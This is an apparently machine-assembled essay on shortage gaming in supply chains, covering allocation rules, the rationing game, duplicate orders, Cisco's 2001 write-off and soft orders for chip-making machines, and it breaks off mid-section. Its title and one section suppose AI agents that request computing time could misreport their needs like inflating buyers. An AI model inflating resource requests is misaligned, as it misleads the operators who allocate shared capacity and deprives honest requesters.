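# Shortage gaming in allocation systems as a model for AI agents misreporting their needs

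## Private needs, reported needs and the rules that connect them

A company that needs 1,000 memory chips and expects its supplier to deliver only half of whatever it orders has a reason to order 2,000. Supply-chain researchers use the term shortage gaming when a buyer changes its requests to win a larger or earlier share of a supply that is short, or that it expects to be short. Inflated orders also distort the supplier's production plans and the way it divides its stock, because it bases both on the orders it receives. It cannot tell from an order for 2,000 chips whether the buyer needs 2,000 or 1,000. The same problem can arise wherever someone divides a limited supply according to stated needs, and AI agents that request computing time may be another case.

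The memory market of 2026 has put many buyers in this position. In May the chief executive of the chip maker Micron said the company could in many cases meet only about half to two thirds of its key customers' demand (Beren, 2026, *Micron's 50% Problem*). By November the Taiwanese memory maker Team Group could not get enough volume through its supply contracts and was also buying on the open market, where prices ran 30 to 50 percent above contract prices (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). A Japanese distributor stopped taking new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones (Wang, 2026, *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*). These reports are evidence of a shortage that would make inflating an order worthwhile, but not that any buyer inflated one.

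### The parts of an allocation system

*Requesters*, such as retailers, hospitals, computing jobs or AI agents, ask for shares of a limited capacity. An *allocator*, such as a manufacturer, the scheduler of a computing cluster or the operator of a system of agents, divides that capacity. Each requester has a *need* that it knows and the allocator does not. It sends the allocator a *report* of that need, which may be false. An *allocation rule* turns all the reports into shares, and everyone knows the rule in advance. A requester is worse off if its share is too small, and usually also if it is too large.

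Most later work on the subject starts from the model in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, published in 1999 by the operations researchers Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere. It has one supplier with limited capacity and several retailers, each of which privately knows how much stock would suit it best. In *Mechanism Design for Capacity Allocation under Price Competition*, Furuhata, Perrussel and Zhang define the allocation rule formally. If the capacity is K and requester i orders m_i, an allocation rule is a function g that takes the whole list of orders and returns a share g_i for each requester. The shares may not add up to more than K, and no share may exceed that requester's order. They call an allocation efficient if it uses all of K whenever the orders add up to K or more.

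A requester's need is the amount it would choose if supply were certain and it bore the cost of any excess. Both conditions matter because of how a requester decides on an amount.

### How much to stock when demand is uncertain

A shop has to order before it knows how many customers will come. The standard model of this decision is named after a newsvendor who buys the day's papers in the morning. If she buys too few, she misses sales, and if she buys too many, she is left with unsold papers. The mathematics seems to go back to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should hold against unpredictable withdrawals.

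Let p be the cost of being one unit short, h the cost of having one unit left over, and Φ(z) the probability that demand is no greater than z. Suppose the newsvendor has z papers and is thinking about one more. With probability 1 − Φ(z) a customer will want it, and she avoids a loss of p. With probability Φ(z) nobody will, and she pays h. She should keep adding papers until the two sides balance, at p(1 − Φ(z)) = hΦ(z), which rearranges to:

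Φ(z) = p / (p + h)

Suppose a missed sale costs p = 3, a leftover unit costs h = 1, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80 units. Then p / (p + h) is 0.75, and the right stock is 60 units, which covers demand three times out of four. Average demand is 40, so a shop can order 50% more than it expects to sell without misreporting anything, because the extra 20 units are part of its need.

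If the supplier takes back unsold stock for free, h is zero and the formula gives 80, the largest possible demand. This is why the definition of need makes the requester bear the cost of any excess. Without that condition, a requester's "need" would grow to cover everything it could conceivably use, and there would be no lower figure against which to judge a report inflated.

### Single-peaked preferences and truthful rules

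In the same example, the newsvendor's expected cost for a stock of z units is 30 + (z − 60)²/40. The cost is lowest, at 30, when the stock is 60 units. It rises to 32.5 at 50 or 70 units and to 40 at 40 or 80. Economists call preferences with this shape *single-peaked*, meaning that a requester has one best amount and is worse off the further its share is from that amount in either direction. For instance, a requester that needs 40 prefers 35 to 30 and 45 to 50. The definition doesn't determine how it ranks 35 against 50, because those are on opposite sides of the peak.

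The assumption that each person has an ideal amount fails for many goods, such as free money, where more is always better. It is natural where a surplus is a burden, as with stock that must be stored, or with work. *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) motivates it with a group of people who must share a fixed amount of labour for pay in proportion to effort. Each member has a preferred amount of work, and those amounts need not add up to the total.

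A requester's *best response* is the report that leaves it best off given the others' reports, and it can change when those reports change. If the other two requesters ask for a total of 50 of the 90 available units, a requester that needs 40 does best by asking for 40, since it then receives exactly that. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of reports in which every requester's report is a best response to the others, so no requester would gain by changing only its own report. With 130 units available for needs of 20, 40 and 60, truthful reports are a Nash equilibrium because every requester already receives its best amount.

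An equilibrium is fairly weak grounds for relying on a rule, because it assumes that all requesters have guessed correctly about each other and gives them little help in making those guesses. Under a *truthful rule*, which economists usually call "strategy-proof", reporting one's real need is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others report. As Sprumont points out, a requester then has to know only its own preferences to work out its best choice.

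Truthfulness by itself is easy to get. An allocator with 90 units could ignore the reports and give 30 to each of three requesters. Nobody would gain by lying, but a requester that needs 20 would get 10 too many and one that needs 60 would get 30 too few. Sprumont therefore also requires efficiency, which in a shortage means that nobody receives more than its best amount, and anonymity, which means that a requester's share depends on its preferences and not on its name.

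### The bullwhip effect and its four causes

Misreported need first drew wide attention as part of a larger puzzle about why orders vary more than sales. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that shops sold Pampers at a fairly steady rate, as one would expect of a product for babies, but distributors' orders varied widely. The company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a 1997 article for managers by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, describes this case and a similar one involving Hewlett-Packard printers. The *bullwhip effect* is the growth in the variability of orders as they pass from customers up to suppliers.

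One explanation for the swings in orders was that people order badly. In 1989 John Sterman published experiments with the "beer game", in which players take the roles of retailer, wholesaler and so on, and see only the orders from the next player down the chain. The swings grew at each step up the chain. Sterman attributed this to players misjudging the system. For example, they tended to forget about beer they had already ordered that was still on its way. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, accept that this happens, but show that buyers who make no mistakes can produce the same swings. A company can train its buyers if the problem is poor judgement, but if they are responding sensibly to their circumstances, training won't help much and the company has to change the circumstances.

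Their analysis begins with an idealised retailer that does not use past sales to forecast future ones. Its supplier can always deliver after a fixed delay, placing an order costs nothing extra, and the price never changes. This retailer orders whatever it sold in the last period, so its orders vary exactly as much as its sales. Dropping each of the four conditions in turn produces one of the four causes of the bullwhip effect.

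The first is *demand signal processing*. After a busy week, a shop refills its shelves and also raises its forecast, so it orders more than it sold. If half of any departure from average demand carries over into the next period, Lee and colleagues' formula shows that the variance of the shop's orders is 75 percent larger than the variance of its sales, even when the supplier delivers without delay. Longer delivery delays increase the difference.

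*Order batching* comes from the cost of placing an order. Procter & Gamble estimated that each invoice cost between $35 and $75 to process, and trucks are cheaper to send full, so customers save up their requirements and order once a month. If they all order at the same time, the supplier sees a spike and then nothing. Some manufacturers received more than 70 percent of a month's orders in its last week. *Price variations* have a similar effect because buyers stock up during a discount and then stop ordering until they have used up the stock.

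The remaining cause is the *rationing game*. A manufacturer that cannot fill every order cuts them all by the same fraction. If retailers expect this, they order more than they otherwise would (in the model's equilibrium, more than the newsvendor amount), then cancel orders when the shortage passes.

Only the rationing game involves misreported need. A retailer that reacts to a busy week, saves up its orders or buys during a discount wants every unit it asks for, whereas a retailer in the rationing game asks for units it hopes not to receive. Large and erratic orders are not enough to identify shortage gaming in a set of records, because honest buyers produce them too.

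### AI agents as requesters

The requester in the rationing game could be an AI agent instead of a shop. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, choosing an action at each step, such as running code or searching documents. The model cannot carry out these actions itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software then either acts on the request or refuses it, sometimes after asking a person.

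Agents therefore request resources in the ordinary course of their work. An agent that has to train a small model may submit a job to a computing cluster and state how many processors it wants and for how long. It may also ask for a tool, such as a connection to a customer database, or for a permission, such as the right to change files in a folder. If several agents draw on one budget of processor hours, their operator is an allocator in the full sense, because it divides limited capacity according to their reports. The equivalent of h is less obvious, because a shop pays for its own unsold stock, whereas the operator, not the agent, normally pays for an idle processor.

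### Three requesters, 90 units and four rules

A small example is enough to compare the main allocation rules. Three requesters need 20, 40 and 60 units, but capacity is only 90, so the total shortage is 30 units. For now, we assume that all three report truthfully.

Under the *proportional rule*, each requester receives the same fraction of its order. Here the fraction is 90/120, or three quarters, and the shares are 15, 30 and 45.

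The *linear rule* takes the same number of units from everyone instead of the same fraction. The 30 missing units come to 10 each, which leaves 10, 30 and 50. (If this would push a very small order below zero, that requester gets nothing and the others absorb the difference.)

Under the *uniform rule*, each requester receives its order up to a common cap, which is set so that the shares exactly use up the supply. An equal split would give each requester 30 units, but the smallest wants only 20, so the other two divide the 10 left over. This makes the cap 35 and the shares 20, 35 and 35. Lariviere and Cachon (1999) compare these three rules in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*.

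Under a *priority order*, which the technical literature calls lexicographic allocation, the allocator ranks requesters without regard to what they order, then fills each order in turn until the supply runs out. If the list happens to run from the smallest need to the largest, the shares are 20, 40 and 30. *Allocation with demand competition* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) compares this rule with the uniform and proportional ones. *Allocating Capacity with Demand Competition* proposes a hybrid rule that favours one retailer over another but guarantees the favoured one only a fixed proportion of the capacity.

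| Rule | Shares for needs of 20, 40 and 60 | Units short |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 15, 30, 45 | 5, 10, 15 |
| Linear | 10, 30, 50 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Uniform | 20, 35, 35 | 0, 5, 25 |
| Priority order, smallest need first | 20, 40, 30 | 0, 0, 30 |

All four rules allocate exactly 90 units and give nobody more than it ordered, so with truthful reports they differ only in how they divide the shortage of 30. The smallest requester loses half its order under the linear rule and nothing under the uniform one. Under a priority order, the shares depend on who comes first. Reversing the list so that the largest requester comes first changes the shares for needs of 20, 40 and 60 to 0, 30 and 60.

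## Order inflation when supply is shared in proportion to orders

Those shares assume that every requester orders what it needs, but in a shortage the proportional rule gives requesters a reason to order more. The requester that needs 60 units receives 45 if it orders 60. Because the allocator cuts every order by the same fraction, it would receive more by ordering more.

*Order inflation* means ordering more than one needs in the hope that the allocator will cut the order back to roughly what one needs. It differs from hoarding out of doubt about future supply, where the buyer wants everything it orders. A requester that inflates its order and receives all of it has to store, discount or return the surplus. That risk is often all that keeps it from ordering even more.

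### The rationing game step by step

Lee and colleagues model one manufacturer and N identical retailers. Each retailer knows the probability distribution of its customers' demand and orders an amount z before anyone knows the manufacturer's output, μ, which is random. If total orders, Q, are no larger than μ, every retailer receives what it ordered. Otherwise the manufacturer divides its output in proportion to orders, so a retailer that ordered z receives zμ/Q.

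What matters to the retailer is the stock it ends up with. Let L(x) be the newsvendor's expected cost of having x units, which counts p for each missed sale and h for each unit left over. The expected cost of an order z then has two terms:

C(z) = P(shortage) × E[L(zμ/Q), given a shortage] + P(no shortage) × L(z)

The retailer pays for whatever part of its order arrives, which is a fraction in a shortage and the whole order otherwise.

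Suppose every retailer orders exactly the newsvendor amount, and one of them considers adding a little. If supply is plentiful, the addition costs it almost nothing, because L is at its minimum there and nearly flat around it. If supply is short, the retailer will receive less than it needs, so anything extra helps. On balance the addition benefits the retailer, so the newsvendor amount can't be a best response. This is the idea behind Lee and colleagues' Theorem 2, which states that the equilibrium order is never smaller than the newsvendor amount. The order is strictly larger if the distributions of output and demand are strictly increasing, which roughly means they have no gaps.

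In a shortage, though, an extra unit of order brings in only a fraction of a unit of stock. Differentiating zμ/Q with respect to z gives

(μ/Q) × (1 − z/Q)

The first factor is the fraction of its order that every retailer receives. The second accounts for the retailer's extra unit also raising Q, which lowers the fraction it receives of everything it had already ordered. With honest orders of 20, 40 and 60 and a capacity of 90, the first factor is 3/4. The largest requester accounts for half of all orders, so ordering one more unit brings it only 3/8 of a unit, while the smallest accounts for a sixth and would get 5/8. A requester that is 15 units short therefore has to add much more than 15 to its order to make up the shortfall.

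To see how large the inflation can get, take two retailers with the costs used earlier (p = 3, h = 1, and demand equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80), so that each needs 60 units. Suppose the manufacturer will have either 60 units in total or enough to fill any order. Setting the derivative of C(z) to zero gives these equilibrium orders:

| Chance of a shortage | Order per retailer | Received in a shortage | Received otherwise |
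|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67 | 30 | 67 |
| 80% | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| 90% | 203 | 30 | 203 |
| 95% | 428 | 30 | 428 |

When the chance of a shortage is 50 percent, the retailers inflate their orders by only about 11 percent. When it is 80 percent, they order more than they could sell on the best possible day. Their orders keep growing as a shortage becomes more certain, because only the risk of receiving the full amount keeps them from ordering more.

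Inflating orders gets neither retailer more stock in a shortage. Because both inflate equally, each receives 30 units, as it would if both had been honest. At an 80 percent chance of shortage, each has an expected cost of 52, compared with 48 if both had ordered 60. But if only one retailer went back to ordering 60, its expected cost would rise to about 56, so neither has a reason to stop inflating.

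Retailers in this position order roughly what they need in quiet periods and much more in busy ones, which is how the rationing game contributes to the bullwhip effect. Lee and colleagues add that this gaming compounds with forecasting. A retailer that has a very good week raises its forecast. It then reasons that other retailers have probably had a good week too and that a shortage is likely, so it inflates its order further. If wholesalers stand between the retailers and the manufacturer, they inflate their orders to the manufacturer, and the retailers, fearing that the wholesalers will run short, inflate theirs as well. All of this can happen without a real shortage, as long as buyers expect one.

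### The same 90 units with inflated orders

Identical retailers end up with identical shares, so in that model inflation wastes money without moving stock from one retailer to another. When needs differ, inflation also redistributes stock. In the earlier example, the requesters need 20, 40 and 60. If only the largest inflates its order, to 120, the orders total 180 and each requester receives half of what it ordered. The largest gets the 60 it needs, and the other two fall from 15 and 30 to 10 and 20.

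It can work out the figure of 120 in advance. If the others order M units between them, a requester that needs n units receives exactly n by ordering

nM / (90 − n)

For the largest requester this is 60 × 60/30 = 120. If all three do the same calculation at once, each assuming that the other two will be honest, they order about 29, 64 and 120. The total is 213 and they receive about 12, 27 and 51, so all of them are still short. When they recalculate using these new orders, the total rises to 357, and after another round to 620. From then on it grows by roughly 70 percent a round.

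The process never settles, because this game has no Nash equilibrium. Whatever the others order, the formula gives each requester an order that would bring it exactly what it needs. In an equilibrium, all three would therefore receive their full needs, but those total 120 units and capacity is 90.

Limiting the size of orders stops the escalation. Suppose the allocator refuses any order larger than its whole capacity of 90. The two larger requesters then order 90 each, and the smallest orders about 51. Orders total about 231 units, while the requesters need only 120. The allocator fills about 39 percent of each order, so the requesters receive 20, 35 and 35. The smallest gets what it needs, while the other two want to order more but can't. Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists under this kind of limit when two retailers compete for the same customers.

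The uniform rule gives these same shares when everyone is honest. The shares match because requesters that order the maximum all receive the same amount, and a requester orders less only if it already gets what it needs.

The allocation itself is tolerable, but the allocator can now learn almost nothing about needs from the orders. The orders would still have been 51, 90 and 90 if the needs had been 20, 36 and 36, or 20, 80 and 80. The manufacturer would be 2 units short of meeting everyone's needs in the first case and 90 short in the second, yet it would see the same orders when deciding whether to build another production line. Lee and colleagues warn that order data from a rationing game can even have negative value, which would mean that a manufacturer plans worse with the orders than without them.

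Even the tolerable shares depend on every requester inflating its order as much as is in its interest. If the smallest requester honestly orders 20 units while the other two place the orders that are best for them, 88 and 90, the smallest receives 9 units. The proportional rule shifts supply from requesters that report honestly to those that don't, even though it looks fair because it treats all orders alike.

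An allocator that serves requesters one at a time cannot take back what it has already given out, so an inflated report early on leaves less for everyone who comes later. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) simulates a planner that visits three requesters in turn and tries to maximize the smallest fraction of need that any of them receives. The paper compares honest and strategic requesters under a rule designed for honest ones, across 1,440 combinations of supply, demand and costs. Strategic reports lowered the planner's result by an average of 36.4 percentage points when supply was 40 percent of expected need, and by 34.0 points when it was 60 percent.

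The loss was smaller when supply was very scarce, because the planner's rule kept shares low even for large reports and exaggeration gained little. It was also smaller when supply was plentiful, because requesters received their full needs anyway. The percentages don't carry over directly, since the simulations assume perfectly calculating requesters and a rule other than the proportional one. Still, the pattern suggests that an allocator should worry most about moderate shortages.

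### The linear rule and orders of any size

The linear rule, which cuts every order by the same number of units, doesn't prevent order inflation. With honest orders, the largest requester receives 50 of the 60 units it needs. Each extra unit it orders raises the total shortage by one unit, which the rule splits equally among the three requesters, so its allocation grows by two thirds of a unit. It can therefore get all 60 units by ordering 75. Orders then exceed capacity by 45, each order is cut by 15, and the shares are 5, 25 and 60.

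The requester needs to inflate its order less here than under the proportional rule, where it had to order 120 to get its 60 units. If all three requesters respond to each other without a limit on orders, there is again no equilibrium, for the same reason. With a limit of 90, the orders are 75, 90 and 90, and the shares are again 20, 35 and 35. Even the smallest requester now orders almost four times what it needs.

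The two rules share a property that Liu calls individual responsiveness: a requester's share strictly increases with its order if the others' orders stay the same. Any requester that would receive less than it needs can therefore reduce the shortfall by ordering slightly more. Cachon and Lariviere find in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* that retailers can manipulate a broad class of allocation rules, not just these two. The uniform rule is not individually responsive, because raising an order that is already above the common cap doesn't change the requester's share.

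In the 90-unit example, everyone knows everyone else's needs, which is rarely true of competing shops. Lariviere and Cachon drop that assumption in their analysis of the proportional and linear rules. Each retailer knows only its own need and has to guess what the others need and how much they will inflate their orders. If capacity turns out to be sufficient, a retailer that inflated its order receives too much. That risk restrains orders, as it does in the rationing game, and Lariviere and Cachon give methods for finding the resulting equilibria. But under either rule there may be no equilibrium, and they show that a retailer can then justify an order of any size above its need.

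An order is justified in this sense if it is the best response to something the other retailers might reasonably do. For the requester that needs 60, ordering 600 is the best response if it expects the other two to order 300 between them. They have good reason to order that much if they expect very large orders from their rivals. This reasoning doesn't favor any particular order size, so the theory predicts that retailers will inflate their orders but not by how much.

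Shares can also fail to match needs. Suppose the requester that needs 40 units expects heavy order inflation and orders 400, while the one that needs 60 expects mild inflation and orders 120, and the smallest requester orders 30. The allocator can fill about 16 percent of each order. The requester that needs 40 gets 65 units, more than it can use, and the one that needs 60 gets fewer than 20. Both ordered sensibly given what they expected, but the one that expected more inflation got most of the stock.

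### Laboratory experiments

It is hard to tell from company records whether people behave this way, because nobody outside a company knows how much it needs. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the need and compare it with the order. Chen, Su and Zhao (2012) did this in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, with one supplier and two retailers. Participants played the retailers and had money at stake. When their orders exceeded the supplier's capacity, each received a share proportional to its order.

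The participants did order more than they needed, but by substantially less than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players usually choose better options over worse ones but make mistakes, and make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. In the most common version of this idea, the probability that a player chooses an order with expected cost C is proportional to

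exp(−C/β)

where β measures how imprecise the player is. As β approaches zero, the player always picks the cheapest option. When β is very large, the choice is close to random.

The 90-unit example illustrates this. Suppose the other two requesters are honest and the largest has the newsvendor's costs, which are lowest when it receives 60 units. Its best order is 120, which brings it those 60 units. An order of 90 would bring it 54 units and cost only 0.9 more than the best order, while an honest order of 60 would bring it 45 units and cost 5.6 more. With β = 1, it chooses 90 about 40 percent as often as 120 and almost never chooses 60. With β = 5, it chooses 60 about a third as often as 120. Inflating by too little adds fairly little to its costs, so an imprecise player does it often.

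In a quantal response equilibrium, players also know that their opponents make mistakes, and this can lower orders further. With a limit of 90, the requester that needs 40 orders the full 90 if it expects its two rivals to calculate perfectly, but its best order is 72 if it expects them to order only 30 and 60. When the Nash prediction is already at the limit, mistakes can only lower the order, so any noise should bring the average below the prediction.

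Chen and colleagues estimated the degree of imprecision from the participants' orders and found that their model fitted the data better than several other behavioural theories. They also found that participants came closer to perfect rationality as they repeated the game, though they might never reach it. So a purchasing manager who has been through several shortages may well inflate orders more than a first-time player. The experiment is good evidence that proportional sharing leads people to inflate their orders, and that the equilibrium calculations above overstate by how much. It is weaker evidence of how much buyers inflate in real markets, where the stakes are higher and they have longer to think.

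A dislike of lying seems unlikely to be the only reason participants held back. In a later experiment, reported in *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, Chen and Zhao (2015) had retailers order without knowing their customers' demand, and found that standard theory also overstates how often they tell the truth. If an aversion to lying were all that kept orders down, people should be at least as honest as the theory predicts. To explain the result, Chen and Zhao keep the quantal response framework and add that people weigh running short differently from having stock left over.

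### Excess phones and pandemic supplies

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from episodes in which orders turned out to be too large, as with Motorola's mobile phones. In early 1995 the company warned that its US distributors might need several months to work through the excess phones they had built up in the last quarter of 1994. Its shares fell by about 10 percent, according to the news site Tech Monitor. The effect lasted into the last quarter of 1995, when, Tech Monitor reported, Motorola's phone sales were 5 percent lower than a year before and its profits were down 15 percent.

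This is how the rationing game ends when supply turns out to be plentiful. Buyers receive in full the orders they had expected the manufacturer to cut, then stop buying until the surplus is gone. But the same thing would have happened if distributors had been too optimistic about Christmas sales. Telling the two explanations apart would require a record of what distributors thought they needed when they ordered, and neither article includes one. Ericsson reported no inventory problems at the time, so the surplus may have had more to do with Motorola's own phones than with the market as a whole.

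The COVID-19 pandemic caused a real and severe shortage of medical supplies. In a 2021 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, raised the concern that states may have requested more supplies than they needed. It also warned that unreliable information about demand made it harder to send supplies where the need was greatest. Salamat and colleagues cite this as an example of the incentive to exaggerate, but the GAO's concern does not establish that states over-requested on purpose. A very large request could also have been honest, since the GAO found that the need for protective equipment and ventilators quickly outpaced the national stockpile, according to the news site Fierce Healthcare.

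Some of the excess was clerical. States sent their requests to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) through an online system. *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that 384 of the 4,280 requests made between January and March 2020, or 9 percent, were repeats with the same identification number and quantity. The auditors point out that such repeats make the total need look larger than it is. They blame a system that could not block duplicates and new users who lacked proper training, and do not suggest that anyone entered a request twice to gain a larger share.

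The records were also too poor to show whether any particular request was inflated. On March 28, 2020, one state asked for 6 million N95 masks. FEMA approved 4.5 million, and its system recorded the delivery of 1.4 million. When auditors asked about the rest, officials could not say whether FEMA had delivered them later or cancelled them. If the state wanted fewer than 6 million masks but expected FEMA to cut its request, that would be order inflation. But it may have wanted all 6 million, either for current patients or to store for the next wave, and the size of the request would be the same in all three cases.

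## Duplicate orders and inflated forecasts

A requester that inflates an order risks receiving all of it, unless it can cancel. In the rationing game, the retailer that needs 60 units orders 90 and no more only because it may have to pay for the surplus. If it could cancel the surplus for free, it could order 900 just as safely.

Free cancellation makes two other kinds of misreporting worthwhile. A buyer places a *duplicate order* when it orders the same goods from several suppliers and cancels the rest once one of them delivers. Each order matches the buyer's real need, so a supplier that looks only at its own books will find nothing wrong, even though the orders together exceed that need. A buyer can also inflate its forecast by placing more *soft orders* than it expects to turn into purchases. A soft order is a non-binding forecast of a purchase, which the buyer can change or cancel at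 no charge.

Buyers place duplicate orders to be served sooner and inflate forecasts so that the supplier will have capacity ready. Unlike order inflation, neither practice depends on the allocator cutting orders.

### A place in two queues

Suppose the wait at each of two distributors is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 weeks, and the two waits are independent. A customer who orders from one distributor waits 6 weeks on average. Ordering from both and taking whichever unit arrives first cuts the average wait to 4 weeks, and the only extra work is cancelling the other order.

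*The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (Armony and Plambeck, 2005) analyzes how duplicate orders affect a manufacturer that doesn't know about them. The manufacturer sells one product through two distributors. Customers arrive at each distributor at random, at an average rate λ, and each wants one unit. If a customer's distributor has run out, then with probability α the customer tries the other one, and if that has run out too, orders from both. Each waiting customer gives up at a rate η and cancels all their orders. The distributors pass all orders and cancellations on to the manufacturer, which produces at a rate μ and assumes that nobody orders twice.

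The manufacturer has to estimate λ and η from its records. If its assumption were true, the best estimates would be the obvious ones: count the orders that arrive each week to get demand, and divide cancellations by the number of waiting orders to get impatience. With duplicate orders, both estimates come out too high. The error in demand is

λαP₀₀

where P₀₀ is the share of the time that both distributors are out of stock. During that time the manufacturer counts a fraction α of its customers twice. The error in impatience is

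μP(D > 0) / (average number of waiting orders)

where D is the number of duplicate orders outstanding. Distributors in the model serve customers with duplicate orders first, so as not to lose the sale. While any duplicates are outstanding, every delivery therefore triggers a cancellation from a customer who has just been served, and the manufacturer mistakes it for a customer who got tired of waiting.

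The errors can be large. Suppose 200 customers a week want the product, the manufacturer makes 160 units a week, and a tenth of the waiting customers give up each week. The queue settles at 400 customers, where the 160 served and the 40 who give up each week equal the 200 who join. If everyone orders from both distributors, the manufacturer receives 400 orders a week and has 800 outstanding. It also receives 240 cancellations a week, 160 from customers who now have their unit and 80 from the 40 who gave up, each cancelling two orders. It concludes that demand is 400 units a week when it is 200, that 30 percent of waiting orders lapse each week when the real rate is 10 percent, and that it loses 240 sales a week when it loses 40.

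### Too little capacity, then too much

A manufacturer that overestimates both demand and customers' impatience builds too much capacity in the long run, as one would expect. But Armony and Plambeck find that it may build too little at first.

The reason is that customers who order from both distributors in effect merge the two into one. A unit that arrives at either can go to someone who is waiting, so fewer customers give up than if each had stayed with one distributor. A manufacturer that doesn't know about the duplicates will misjudge how many sales an extra unit of capacity would save. The extra unit saves more sales in the merged system when capacity is scarce, because there is nearly always an order for it to fill, and fewer when capacity is ample, because the merged system loses hardly any sales. Even if the manufacturer knew the true λ and η, it would therefore build too little if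 capacity were expensive and too much if it were cheap.

In one of Armony and Plambeck's numerical examples, total demand averages 2 units per period, capacity starts at 2.5, and each distributor stocks up to 10 units. For simplicity, customers leave at once if neither distributor can serve them, but the manufacturer still records both of their orders. The model's formula implies that both distributors are out of stock only about 0.2 percent of the time. Duplicates are so rare that the manufacturer estimates demand almost exactly right, and the main problem is that it misjudges the value of capacity. If capacity is expensive, the manufacturer cuts it below the best level.

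With less capacity, however, the distributors run out more often, more customers order twice, and the estimates rise. Armony and Plambeck let the manufacturer estimate and adjust repeatedly. In all their numerical experiments, capacity settled at a level that was too high. The excess was 20 percent in one of the modelled examples, according to the trade magazine MHL News. Demand never changes in these experiments, so the surplus does not come from an unforeseen slump.

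Plambeck described the model to the magazine as "not very realistic" and simplified to teach a lesson. For instance, its customers order twice with a fixed probability, while real customers presumably do so more often as waits get longer. That would make the errors worst in a severe shortage, when a manufacturer is most likely to be deciding whether to expand.

### Cisco's surplus in 2001

Armony and Plambeck wrote their paper in response to a write-off by Cisco, which makes the routers and switches that direct internet traffic. Cisco's sales had grown from $69 million in 1990 to nearly $19 billion in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths*. In 2000 Cisco could not build some products fast enough, and some customers waited months. It stocked up on components with long delivery times and committed to buying more.

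On April 16, 2001, Cisco (2001) said that it expected revenue for the quarter to fall about 30 percent from the previous quarter's $6.7 billion. It also announced that it would cut about 8,500 jobs and take a charge of about $2.5 billion for excess inventory. It eventually recorded a charge of $2.25 billion, which it reduced by $187 million the next quarter, mainly because it settled some purchase commitments for less than expected.

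Cisco blamed the economy for the write-off. Its finance chief, Larry Carter, said demand had exceeded the company's expectations for most of 2000 and then dropped unexpectedly. Armony and Plambeck argue that estimation errors caused the write-off and that the downturn was not solely to blame. Plambeck told MHL News that the losses would have been much smaller if managers had recognized the double orders in the backlog.

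The evidence that Cisco's customers placed duplicate orders is weak. Ian Bell, a former middle manager at the company, told the Los Angeles Times that some customers had been "double- and triple-ordering products just so they could get them on time." But Bell left in 1999, before the worst of the shortage, so he can't have had inside knowledge of the orders in late 2000. The evidence for a real slump in demand is much stronger. The telephone companies Sprint and WorldCom cut their spending in December 2000, some smaller carriers went bankrupt, and failed internet companies were selling barely used Cisco equipment on eBay. Duplicate orders also can't directly explain the fall in revenue, because a customer who cancels a duplicate still buys one unit.

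Duplicate orders could still help explain why Cisco had so much stock when revenue fell. Cisco's products had cost it about 35 cents per dollar of sales the year before, so $2.25 billion of stock would have sold for around $6.4 billion. That is nearly a quarter's revenue at the peak, and about three times the $2 billion drop in quarterly revenue. One bad quarter doesn't leave a surplus that large. Cisco's annual report for 2001 gives part of the reason. The company had been buying components with long delivery times based on its forecasts, so it was committed well beyond the current quarter.

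Duplicates in the backlog would have raised those forecasts, but so would a decade of 75 percent annual growth. A former vice president, Mike Moone, gave the newspaper another explanation: Cisco had expected orders to fall in late 1999 because of the Y2K software bug, ran short when they rose instead, and then overcompensated.

The timing doesn't help separate these explanations. Customers cancel duplicate orders when supply recovers. In early 2001, Computerworld New Zealand's *Cisco misses earnings forecast* reported that Cisco's component shortage seemed to be over just as its customers' spending slowed, so cancelled duplicates and cancelled projects would have reached Cisco in the same months. It seems likely that the slump caused most of the damage and that duplicates made it worse, but nobody can say by how much without a count of the duplicates.

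### Soft orders for chip-making machines

Forecasts are better documented than duplicate orders, because two studies by the same four researchers followed individual soft orders from the first forecast to delivery or cancellation. Both studies concern the machines that chip makers install in their factories. The machines cost about $1.4 million on average, and suppliers take months to build them to each customer's specification. A chip maker forecasts its purchases two years or more ahead but usually places a firm order only three to six months before it wants delivery. To deliver on time, the supplier often has to start work while the order is still soft.

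The chip maker has good reason to forecast more machines than it needs. A missing machine can hold up an entire factory, and industry observers estimate that a one-hour delay in installing capacity costs more than $100,000. A surplus soft order costs the chip maker nothing. If the chip maker cancels, it can say that demand fell or that its existing machines are working better than expected, and the supplier can't check.

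Cohen, Ho and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, followed one large chip maker's dealings with one supplier for 18 months from January 1999. The chip maker placed 143 soft orders and cancelled 43 of them. Of the 100 that became purchases, 76 had their delivery date changed.

Cohen and colleagues wanted to know how seriously the supplier took these forecasts. They treat its decision as a newsvendor problem in which it chooses a starting date instead of a quantity. If p is the probability of cancellation, the expected cost of starting on a given date is

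p × c × (months of work before cancellation) + (1 − p) × [h × (months early) + g × (months late)]

Let c be the cost per month of working on an order that the buyer later cancels, h the cost of holding a finished machine for a month, and g the cost of being a month late. Cohen and colleagues estimate these costs by finding the values that would make the supplier's actual behaviour the best decision. Setting g to 1, they estimate c at 2.1 and h at 3.0.

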